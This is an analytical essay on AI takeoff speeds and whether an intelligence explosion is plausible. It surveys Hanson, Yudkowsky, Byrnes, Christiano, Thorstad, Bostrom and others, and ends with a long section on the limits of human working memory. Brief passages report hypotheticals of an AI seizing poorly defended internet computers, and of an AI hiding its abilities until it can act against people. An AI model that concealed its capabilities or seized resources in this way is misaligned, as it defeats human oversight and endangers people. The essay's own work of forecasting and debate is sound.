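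Hanson tried to test the theory against history. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson thought all three had raised them by similar amounts. He also argued that farming led to writing, not the other way round, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. An AI that could change every part of its design might still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

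Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of growth rates as the measure. If a new kind of wolf hunted 20 per cent better but needed 10 per cent more energy, and prey was limited, the wolf population could fall. Hanson's measure would count this as a decline, even though the wolves had become better hunters. The objection to counting populations is fair, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory without a historical test, and he acknowledged that he had never tried to derive one.

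Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) reads the report as arguing that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even worse, so AI would be much better than people at AI research and would rapidly improve itself. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights applies here too, but it may support his case less if a million copies of an AI can each look for small insights and share them immediately, because the copies would themselves be a large community.

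### Hardware that is already there

A mind made of software can also use any suitable computer that already exists. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people. He also suggested that an AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against its rivals. If AI lacked only better software, it could improve enormously without anyone building new chips.

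Two guests in the debate described how this could happen legally. Carl Shulman argued that whoever first made cheap software copies of human brains could run them as research staff on rented computers and get far more progress per dollar than by hiring people. James Miller, an economist, estimated that a group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours.

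Hanson replied that keeping such workers for your own research isn't cheap, even if they cost little to run, because you give up the money you could have made by renting them out. Companies that try to do everything in-house also tend to be less efficient than smaller firms that trade with each other. These are reasons for a profit-seeking company to share its AI, but they wouldn't stop a company or government that cared more about staying ahead than about the lost income.

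A more serious problem is that spare hardware leads to a sudden rise only if the software comes late, after computers have become much more powerful than the AI needs. Miller himself expected the first human-level AI to appear as soon as anyone could afford to run it, even if it needed ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Its makers would already be using all the hardware they could pay for and would have none left to run a thousand copies.

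### A sudden rise without recursive self-improvement

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, none of which AI would need to do itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI systems automating AI research, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of work. By the definition used here, the takeoff Byrnes describes isn't an intelligence explosion, because recursive self-improvement doesn't drive it.

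Byrnes argues that large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, however much companies add to them. He expects a different kind of AI, based on the methods the human brain uses to learn. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. With this one design, humans have learned to farm, build computers and fly into space, though none of these activities existed when it evolved. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found yet.

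He also thinks the core would need very little computing power. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a system to human level from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest LLMs of 2022. Existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of such systems.

This explains why the last stretch might take little work, but Byrnes also has to explain why such an AI wouldn't first spend years at a mediocre level. He argues that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful quickly but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then took little more.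 He concludes that nearly all the hard work will be over by the time a brain-like AI can do impressive things that LLMs can't.

From there, researchers could give it more neurons, run it faster or copy it. Byrnes sees nothing that would delay them for long. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would make much more sense once somebody understood in outline how the brain works. He expects the transition to take up to two years. At the fastest, a single training run might cross both thresholds in the same week.

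The strongest objection in the comments comes from a reader whom another commenter addresses as Ryan. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics card, researchers will have a weaker version of the new method that needs perhaps a thousand times as much computing, and somebody will run it on an enormous cluster. That system could already automate large parts of AI research, and people could combine it with LLMs to make it useful sooner. So progress would be spread over several stages.

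Ryan also questions the AlphaZero comparison. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from the level of a skilled human player to far above the best one. In other areas he expects the climb to be steeper near the level of the best people. Another commenter adds that evolution makes only small changes that are each useful, so the brain is probably a collection of many separate innovations. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, get a moderately capable AI, and need years to find the others.

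A third commenter gives Byrnes some support on this point. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in. People who study the brain could be in the same position. Byrnes himself answers that a half-finished brain-like AI wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so it wouldn't impress anyone.

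That answer makes Byrnes's low estimate easier to defend but less interesting. He starts counting only when the new AI surpasses LLMs, so the better LLMs get, the less distance remains to superintelligence. If LLMs could already do most human work, a jump from there to superintelligence in 30 person-years would still matter, but it wouldn't happen in the world Byrnes expects, which is much like today's. Ryan is more convincing about the early versions of the new AI. People already own huge clusters and have strong reasons to use them, so someone would very likely try the new method at large scale before it became efficient.

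### What each version predicts

| Version | Length of the sudden rise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's three premises | Decades at most, more likely years | AI better than the best researchers builds successors whose gains keep shrinking |
| The speed explosion | Four years on the 1996 figures | Faster designers don't shorten the time it takes to produce better chips |
| Yudkowsky's self-improving AI | Days to months after it passes the threshold | AI does most of the work on its own successors for years and progress stays steady |
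| Byrnes's brain-like AI | From about a week to two years | Brain-like AI surpasses LLMs, then needs many years of research to surpass people |

Good gave no duration for the explosion, so only a failure to build better successors at all would count clearly against his argument.

Yudkowsky's version is hard to test in advance because he didn't say where the threshold lies. If an AI helps with AI research and no explosion follows, a supporter can say that the AI was still too weak or could change only part of its own design. Both replies become less plausible as AI takes over more of the research.

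Slow progress in LLMs wouldn't be evidence against Byrnes's view, since he expects the important work to look like an obscure research topic until very late. He also says that without human help, LLMs will never be able to carry out a project such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. If an LLM did that, he would be wrong about what LLMs can do, but he could still be right that a brain-like AI would improve very quickly.

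## The case for fast growth without an explosion

A third view, between the other two, is that AI will transform the world within decades but never suddenly leave people behind. Some who hold it, like the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, think AI will improve continuously, so that a slightly weaker system comes before every powerful one. Others think rising costs and shortages will stop recursive self-improvement from accelerating for long. The two ideas are independent, and Christiano accepts only the first.

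### Christiano's test of gradual takeoff

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of just under 3 per cent a year, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent.

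So "slow" here means that there is a build-up, which could be over in a few years. A later Astral Codex Ten post compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

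Christiano also expects AI that improves AI to produce "runaway growth". But he does not expect a sudden jump, because he thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. If growth kept accelerating, his gradual takeoff would still be an intelligence explosion as defined here.

World output may be a poor measure of whether AI is improving gradually. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could improve steadily but have little effect on the economy until it was almost able to transform it. A reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which human output stays at 100 and AI output is added to it.

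| World output | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | about 101 | about 100 |
| At the start of that doubling | 200 | 112.5 |
| One year later | 400 | 225 |

In the first case, output almost doubles in the four years beforehand, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff is slow. In the second case, takeoff is fast. But AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, so a "fast" result on this test doesn't show that the technology jumped.

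Christiano originally put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 per cent, but in the reply he raised it to 40 or 50 per cent, mostly for scenarios close to the boundary. He thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. People and AI can produce more together than they would separately, and research needs computers as well as workers. However, most AI systems might work on AI research, where few people work now, so progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

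### Yudkowsky's main objection

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that some weaker system comes before every powerful one, but denied that the weaker system must have nearly as much effect. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. He thought an AI with 95 per cent of the technology of a world-changing one might have less than 10 per cent of its impact.

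He compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows more than twenty-thousandfold. A small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could make a similarly large difference to its growth.

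Astral Codex Ten found Yudkowsky's reactor analogy confusing, because AI has no counterpart to the neutrons that a reactor loses. Any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold in some sense, so the speed of takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes. AI can also contribute to its successor before it can build one alone, as a programming assistant does when it makes researchers slightly faster. A sudden takeoff would require a long gap between such tools and an AI that can do everything. Yudkowsky's analogy shows that this gap is possible, but not that it exists.

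The two men also disagreed about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a simple change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful and will take any easy improvement they can find. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change to a mind can make it capable in many new fields at once. Christiano's explanation weakens the analogy between evolution and AI development, but it doesn't rule out a similar change that companies have so far missed.

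Yudkowsky had more practical reasons to doubt that economic growth would give any warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after they worked, and an AI planning to act against people might hide its abilities until it could succeed. He expected the economy to stay on its usual path until the world abruptly ended. This is a strong objection to treating economic output as a warning sign, but AI could still be improving smoothly even if output didn't show it.

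### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human level, but doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His five objections have quite different implications for growth.

The first is about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers sustained growth this fast an extraordinary claim that a few suggestive considerations can't support. This is a reason to give an explosion a low probability, but we can't infer from it what growth would look like instead.

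The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He admits that AI might cope better than people with the growing mass of existing knowledge, but argues that the remaining problems would be hard for any researcher. He also distrusts Chalmers's example of Turing, because Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Taken alone, this objection implies slower growth, not a plateau, and enough extra AI researchers could still make growth accelerate.

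Thorstad's third objection is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. Suppose AI can speed up nine-tenths of AI research, but the last tenth takes as long as before. If AI does its share a hundred times faster, research as a whole runs about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI can't make it more than ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. The bottleneck would stop research from getting ever faster, but research could continue at ten times its old speed indefinitely, a scenario Ord considers dangerous even without an explosion.

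The fourth objection, physical and resource limits, does predict a plateau. Thorstad gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He also mentions a 1960 model in which world population would reach infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth in AI must level off somewhere too, but we can't tell from these examples whether it will do so just above human level or far beyond it.

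Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If that pattern holds, AI would improve at a steady rate as long as computing power kept growing exponentially. The chess and Go results are Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so some of this slowness comes from the choice of scale. Thorstad could fairly reply that anyone who prefers another scale has to explain why it measures intelligence better.

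### Bostrom's equation

Thorstad also examines the case for an explosion that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defined the speed at which intelligence rises as "optimization power", the design effort going into AI, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence.

Let I be an AI's intelligence, and suppose the AI does the design work, so that effort is proportional to I. Everything then depends on recalcitrance, with k as a constant:

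- If recalcitrance stays the same, dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, dI/dt = kI², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, dI/dt = k, and growth is only linear.

Bostrom derived an intelligence explosion by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. He supposed that, before AI could contribute much to its own design, a roughly constant human effort would double its capacity every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law combined with better software. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last. On his figures, intelligence would approach infinity after 18 months.

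Thorstad rejects both parts of this comparison. The effort wasn't constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. And doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the intelligence. He argues that, with these corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance rises. His argument is a serious problem for Bostrom's forecast, though it doesn't show that recalcitrance rises fast enough to cancel the extra effort from AI.

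Bostrom had other reasons for expecting rapid improvement. Engineers could refine the first software copy of a human brain, give an AI far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but sees no reason to expect the gains to last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single missing insight might be enough. Thorstad replies that this restates the hope behind the theory without giving any evidence for it. Byrnes later tried to supply that evidence with an argument from the brain.

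### Growth from many inputs

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth but not an intelligence explosion. They worked on AI forecasting before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did the growth of cities and changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He thinks AI will likewise need new supply chains, complementary inventions in other industries and customers for what it makes.

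Economists call two inputs complementary when more of one makes the other more useful. Erdil's example is an army, where excellent generals achieve little with only a hundred soldiers. For AI research, the inputs include thinking, data and computing power for experiments. If millions of AI researchers suddenly appeared while the supply of chips stayed about the same, they might soon be waiting for their experiments to finish. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind despite having less computing power. Erdil answered that either input can be the scarce one, so a badly run laboratory can waste an enormous number of chips.

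The comparison with the Industrial Revolution mostly concerns how intelligence turns into economic growth. An AI could become far more capable inside a data centre while farming and transport stayed as they were, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects. The shortage of computing power is a better argument against an explosion, because it affects AI research itself. But Besiroglu said the evidence on how strongly it would slow research was poor. He also thought that if AI able to do human work arrived as early as 2027, a takeoff driven by software alone would be quite likely, because only rapid improvements in software could have produced such AI so soon.

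Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu put it a few years earlier. Over the previous decade, the computing power used for training had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu counted roughly one major new ability every three years, such as playing complex games or using language. He thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. He said he would change his mind if an AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

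Erdil thinks the case for a feedback loop gets much stronger once hardware, factories and data collection grow along with software. He and Besiroglu discussed economic growth of more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in less than three years, so an economy could meet Christiano's condition of a four-year doubling without an intelligence explosion.

### Two forecasts from 2026

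Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks current trends point to a fairly continuous takeoff. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had first worried about AI whose arguments people would struggle to follow, or whose reasoning they couldn't monitor. He thought existing systems weren't capable enough for that. He expects many of the problems to show up early enough for people to work on them, so his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead instead of first trying to work out how to make superintelligence safe. He admits that safety methods will have to keep working when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over, and that an AI might behave well until then.

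Planning like this makes sense if progress is continuous, but an explosion within the five years would disrupt it. Shah's judgement also depends on what AI could do in December 2025, when Robert Wiblin recorded the interview. 80,000 Hours released it in June 2026.

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that recent evidence pointed to much faster gains in AI capability in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. This fits his long-held view that the feedback loop would speed up gradually and then become very fast.

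### Why none of this implies millennia

None of these people argues that human-level AI is thousands of years away. In his reply, Christiano named the 2030s as the most likely time for AI that transforms the world. Erdil rejected extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated so far, a method that he associated with Hanson and that gives a timeline of centuries.

Limits on the self-improvement loop don't imply that takeoff would take millennia. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, but only 20 years if it doubled every two years. A physical ceiling would stop progress once it was reached, but wouldn't slow the rise before then.

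Linear growth comes closest to supporting the slow view. If a measure of intelligence doubles in the first year and then rises by the same amount every year, ten doublings take 1,023 years. But the first three take only seven years, and AI wouldn't need to be a thousand times better than people to far surpass them. Chess programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them easily while their ratings rose roughly in a straight line.

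## Why human working memory is small and whether doubling it is hard

None of the limits described so far would stretch a takeoff over millennia, but a limit built into thinking itself might. Perhaps some fundamental obstacle makes it extremely hard to enlarge working memory from five items to ten. This obstacle couldn't come only from the chemistry of neurons or the way evolution works, because engineers designing a mind from scratch could then avoid it.

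Psychologists disagree about why the human store is so small, and to some extent about how small it is.

### How many items people can hold

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) compared two limits that looked alike. When people heard a single tone and had to say which one of a set it was, they began to make mistakes once the set contained more than about six tones, or roughly 2.5 bits of information per judgement (2^2.5 ≈ 6). When people heard a list and repeated it back, they managed about seven items, and that number depended little on how many bits each item carried. A decimal digit carries more than three times as much information as a binary digit (a 0 or a 1), yet people can repeat almost as many decimal digits as binary digits.

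Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks, however much each contains. He described a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who taught himself to hear binary digits in groups of five and give each group a number. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

List tests may overstate working memory, because people can silently rehearse the list and group its items. In 2001 Nelson Cowan looked at tests that made both difficult and arrived at a smaller number. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a 2025 review, gives the revised estimate as 4 ± 1 chunks. Read, Manrique and Walker point out in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (2022) that Miller's "plus or minus two" is the range of values likely to turn up in practice, not a statistical margin of error. So five items is the bottom of Miller's range and the top of Cowan's, and ten is above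 both.

Much of the evidence for a limit of about four items comes from vision. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people an array of coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later they showed it again, sometimes with one square changed. People made almost no errors with up to three squares, and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

Researchers often turn scores like these into a capacity with a formula by Harold Pashler. Suppose a person remembers K of N squares. If one square changes, there is a K/N chance that the person remembers it and notices the change. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "changed" as often as when nothing has changed, which is the false-alarm rate F. The rate of correctly spotted changes is then H = K/N + (1 − K/N)F, which gives K = N(H − F)/(1 − F). Someone who spots 55 per cent of changes among eight squares, with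 10 per cent false alarms, has a capacity of 8 × 0.45/0.9, or four. The formula assumes that people either remember a square or don't, which some psychologists reject.

Repeating digits and spotting changes are easier than reasoning. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate to each other at once. They used graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. If a fertiliser helps wheat only in wet soil, that is a two-way interaction. If this holds for one variety of wheat but not another, it is a three-way interaction. People have to consider all the factors together, so they can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions people did no better than chance.

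Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005). The university warned that workers in high-technology workplaces who have too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A person who can repeat seven digits may therefore be able to relate only about four variables. Relating variables is closer to what someone designing an AI has to do, so it is the better measure for the dispute about takeoff.

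### Four explanations of the limit

A general shortage of brain tissue can't fully explain why human working memory is small, because the same brain stores tens of thousands of words in long-term memory. Psychologists have proposed several more specific explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the brain has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one item or nothing. Weiwei Zhang and Luck supported this in 2008 with a test in which people saw several colours and then had to pick one of them out on a colour wheel. With more than about three colours, people gave more random answers, but their other answers didn't get less precise. If this is right, holding ten items would take more slots, which means more tissue of a kind the brain already has. The extra slots would also need connections to whatever uses their contents. If every slot had to connect directly to every other, doubling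 the slots from five to ten would raise the number of connections from 10 to 45.

Others think working memory has no slots. Wei Ji Ma and colleagues, quoted by Read and colleagues, describe it as a "limited resource" that people distribute flexibly among all the items they are holding. On this view, there is no maximum number of items, but each new item makes memory of the others less precise. Experiments by Paul Bays and Masud Husain support this, because precision fell as soon as people had to remember two items instead of one. Slot theorists answer that several slots can hold copies of the same item when there are few to remember.

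Suppose the resource is divided equally among items, and the variance of a person's errors is inversely proportional to each item's share. Going from five items to ten halves every share and multiplies the typical error by the square root of two, or about 1.4. To keep errors as small as before, the brain would need twice the resource, for example twice as many active neurons. Tissue, or at least energy use, would again have to grow in proportion to the number of items.

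A third explanation is interference. Items that resemble each other get mixed up, which is why people find the letters B, D and P harder to remember in order than letters whose names don't rhyme. In a simple model, each item is a random pattern of activity across the same set of neurons, and the memory is the sum of the patterns. Recalling one item therefore picks up noise from the others, with a variance proportional to the number of other items divided by the number of neurons. Going from five items to ten raises the number of others from four to nine, so keeping the same accuracy takes 2.25 times as many neurons. Real items are often much more alike than random patterns, so a new code that makes their patterns more distinct would be a better remedy than adding neurons.

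John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed in 1995 that the limit on working memory comes from the timing of brain rhythms. In their model, the neurons for each item fire together in one cycle of a fast rhythm, and the sequence of items repeats with each cycle of a slower one. With about 40 fast cycles and 6 slow cycles per second, the brain can hold roughly seven items. Holding ten would require a slow rhythm of 4 cycles per second or a fast rhythm of 60. But the neurons for an item may lose their activity before they fire again if the slow rhythm slows down, and speeding up the fast rhythm leaves less time to keep neighbouring items separate. Adding neurons would not help with either problem, so a brain like this would need a different architecture to hold many more items, such as two stores running side by side.

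Experiments haven't settled which explanation is right, and several may be partly right. On the simple versions given here, doubling the number of items takes two to five times as much of some resource, or a rearrangement. That could be difficult for a brain, but it wouldn't hold up engineers for thousands of years. Any fundamental obstacle is more likely to lie in what a mind does with the items than in storing them.

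### Counting the combinations

The number of ways to combine items grows much faster than the number of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one.

| What a mind might consider | Five items | Ten items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 | 45 | 4.5 times |
| Groups of four | 5 | 210 | 42 times |
| Subsets of any size | 32 | 1,024 | 32 times |
| Orders in which to arrange all the items | 120 | 3,628,800 | 30,240 times |

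Suppose a mind checks one combination or ordering every hundredth of a second. With five items in working memory, it can check every subset in about a third of a second and every ordering in 1.2 seconds. With ten items, the subsets take about ten seconds and the orderings about ten hours. A mind that had to do this each time it thought about anything would be much better off with a small working memory.

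The obstacle is severe only if a mind has to consider all the combinations, and people don't seem to work that way. Someone with ten errands groups nearby shops and buys the frozen food last, rather than comparing all 3.6 million possible routes. If comparing pairs is enough, doubling working memory from five items to ten multiplies the number of comparisons by only 4.5, and many of them could be made at the same time.

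The strongest argument that a combinatorial explosion is unavoidable comes from the theory behind the experiment with interactions. Halford and Phillips, with William Wilson, argued in 1998 that people are limited by the number of variables they can relate in parallel, and that this limit is about four. In their model, each variable is represented by a set of units, and a relation needs a separate unit for every combination of one unit from each variable. If each variable takes ten units, a relation between four variables takes 10,000, and every further variable multiplies this by ten. A relation between ten variables would need ten billion units, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons.

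This would explain why a brain might stop at four. But it depends on one way of coding relations, and others need much less space. In the 1990s Tony Plate developed a code that squeezes a combination of patterns into a new pattern of the same size as the originals. This adds some noise, which a further step can often clean up. A plain table of facts also saves space, because it needs a row only for each known fact, not for every possible combination.

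The results of the 2005 experiment fit this theory, but they also fit simpler ones. If each variable has two values, a person has to keep track of 8 conditions in a three-way interaction, 16 in a four-way and 32 in a five-way. Performance might have collapsed because each added variable doubled the work, or because people have about four slots and the fifth variable didn't fit.

How much a larger working memory would help also depends on the problem. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) models mathematically how people can have all the information they need to draw a conclusion but still miss it, because they can connect only a few pieces at once. Working in stages sometimes gets around this limit. A detective with eight clues can combine four into one finding and four into another, and then put the two findings together. This doesn't work if the clues mean nothing until all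 eight are considered together, as with a high-order interaction. A mind that could hold ten items would have its biggest advantage on problems of that kind, but nobody knows how much of AI research consists of them.

### Chimpanzees, crows and children

One way to judge whether doubling working memory is hard is to check whether it has already doubled during evolution. Read and colleagues reviewed the experiments on chimpanzees and estimated their working memory at 2 ± 1 items, compared with Miller's estimate of 7 ± 2 for people. They found chimpanzees comparable to children of about four or five.

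Tetsuro Matsuzawa's *Primate Memory* puts the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans between five and seven million years ago. If that ancestor had a chimpanzee's capacity of about two items, working memory in the human line has since doubled nearly twice by Miller's figure of seven items, or once by Cowan's figure of four. Either way, evolution would have made, by blind search, a proportional increase at least as large as going from five items to ten. The next doubling could be harder, but there would be no general reason to think that doubling working memory is close to impossible.

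The estimate for chimpanzees is open to doubt. Read, who first proposed it in 2008, inferred it from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts, which requires keeping track of a nut, a hammer and an anvil. Tests of memory for lists have given very different results. *Smarter than the Average Primate* (2006), a blog post about this research, describes a task in which chimpanzees pressed stimuli in the order they had appeared. All the adults tested did at least as well as people. In a 2007 experiment from Matsuzawa's laboratory, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu saw five numerals for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. He touched the squares in the right order about 80 per cent of the time, while university students managed about 40 per cent. Critics replied that Ayumu had practised far more, and that people who practised could match him.

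Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, gave two carrion crows a working memory test adapted from one for rhesus monkeys and estimated their capacity at about four items, much the same as the monkeys'. People also manage three or four in visual tests, and *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* describes similar limits in birds and primates. A crow's brain weighs around 10 grams and a person's about 1,300. If these tests measure the same thing in each species, people can hold hardly any more items than crows, despite having brains more than a hundred times heavier.

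That could mean that the store is very hard to enlarge, or that evolution had little reason to enlarge it because other changes to the brain were more useful. Even if the store is hard to enlarge, that gives little support to the slow view. People have done far more than crows with a store of about the same size, so a mind can evidently become much more capable without a larger one. Minds far more capable than a physicist's might be possible within the same limit.

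Evidence suggests that storing items and using them are quite different abilities. According to *The prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 review, rhesus monkeys need more than three months of daily practice to learn a three-move plan and get it right 90 per cent of the time. Their visual store is apparently large enough for three moves, so something else must limit them. The crow experiment also showed that crows, like monkeys, have largely independent capacities for the left and right halves of the visual field, so brains already seem to run two small stores side by side, at least for vision.

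All of this rests on few studies, and they used different tests. *In the Light of Evolution* (2014) contains a chapter whose author was struck by how little anyone had compared working memory across species.

Ordinary childhood may be the clearest example of working memory doubling. Read and colleagues argue that human working memory capacity grows roughly linearly from infancy until about puberty, when it reaches the adult level. On their figures, it more than doubles after the age of five. But a child's brain is close to its adult size by about six, so most of that growth can't come from extra tissue. Better connections, faster processing and more control over attention are likelier causes. Some of the growth also comes from learning to rehearse and from knowing more words and numbers, which would make the chunks larger without increasing their number.

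### What practice can and can't change

Adults can make their chunks larger too. Around 1980, Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student with an ordinary memory to repeat back lists of digits. He started with a span of about seven and reached 79 after about 230 hours of practice over 20 months. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups.

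When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory, and his working memory hadn't grown. Someone who saw only his digit score would have concluded that his capacity had gone up elevenfold. Any comparison that counts items can mislead in this way if we don't check what counts as one item.

*The Power (and limits?) of Chunking*, an online discussion post, asks whether people can get around their memory limits forever by continuing to abstract their thoughts. Halford and his colleagues gave a reason to doubt it. Once a driver treats speed as a single idea, it takes up one place in memory instead of the two that distance and time would need. But to work out what happens to the speed if the distance doubles and the time stays the same, the driver has to unpack it into distance and time again. Chunking saves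 room by hiding the relations inside a chunk, so it helps least when a person needs to think about those relations.

Attempts to train working memory directly have been disappointing. Working memory correlates with reasoning ability (Hahn and Rose, 2020, *Working Memory as an Indicator for Comparative Cognition*), and Read and colleagues cite a study in which memory skills at age five predicted school results six years later better than IQ did. It was therefore exciting when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that a few weeks of memory exercises raised scores on reasoning tests, but later studies mostly failed to confirm this. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of 87 publications and found that people got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, with no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind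 of training.

The failure has at least two possible explanations. The exercises may not have enlarged the store, in which case they show only that adults can't enlarge it by practising. Or a larger store may not make people reason better. Read and colleagues mention research suggesting that memory and reasoning are correlated because both depend on controlling attention. Neither explanation rules out giving a mind a larger store by changing its design, although the second would make that less worthwhile.

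### Why evolution may have stopped at a handful

If holding ten items in working memory would be useful and wouldn't take many more resources, why can't people do it? Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg have argued that anyone who wants to improve on evolution should first explain why evolution hasn't already made the improvement.

Human working memory may be small for several reasons. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and food was scarce for most of human history, so a larger store may have needed too much energy. Evolution also works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If holding ten items requires a new code or a second store with its own controls, half of the change might have been worse than none. And people may have had little use for a larger store before writing and mathematics, which are very recent. An engineer who can redesign the whole system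 and pay for the electricity has none of these problems.

Evolution's failure to double human working memory is weak evidence that it can't be done. The evidence would be stronger if selection had strongly favored a larger working memory for a long time, but the crows and monkeys suggest that it may not have. None of the explanations of the human limit requires a limitation that would apply to every mind, and the one calculation in which a larger memory needs enormous resources depends on a particular code. Some unknown problem of control might still get much worse between five items and ten. Nobody can rule that out, but this uncertainty isn't a reason to expect AI progress to take millennia.

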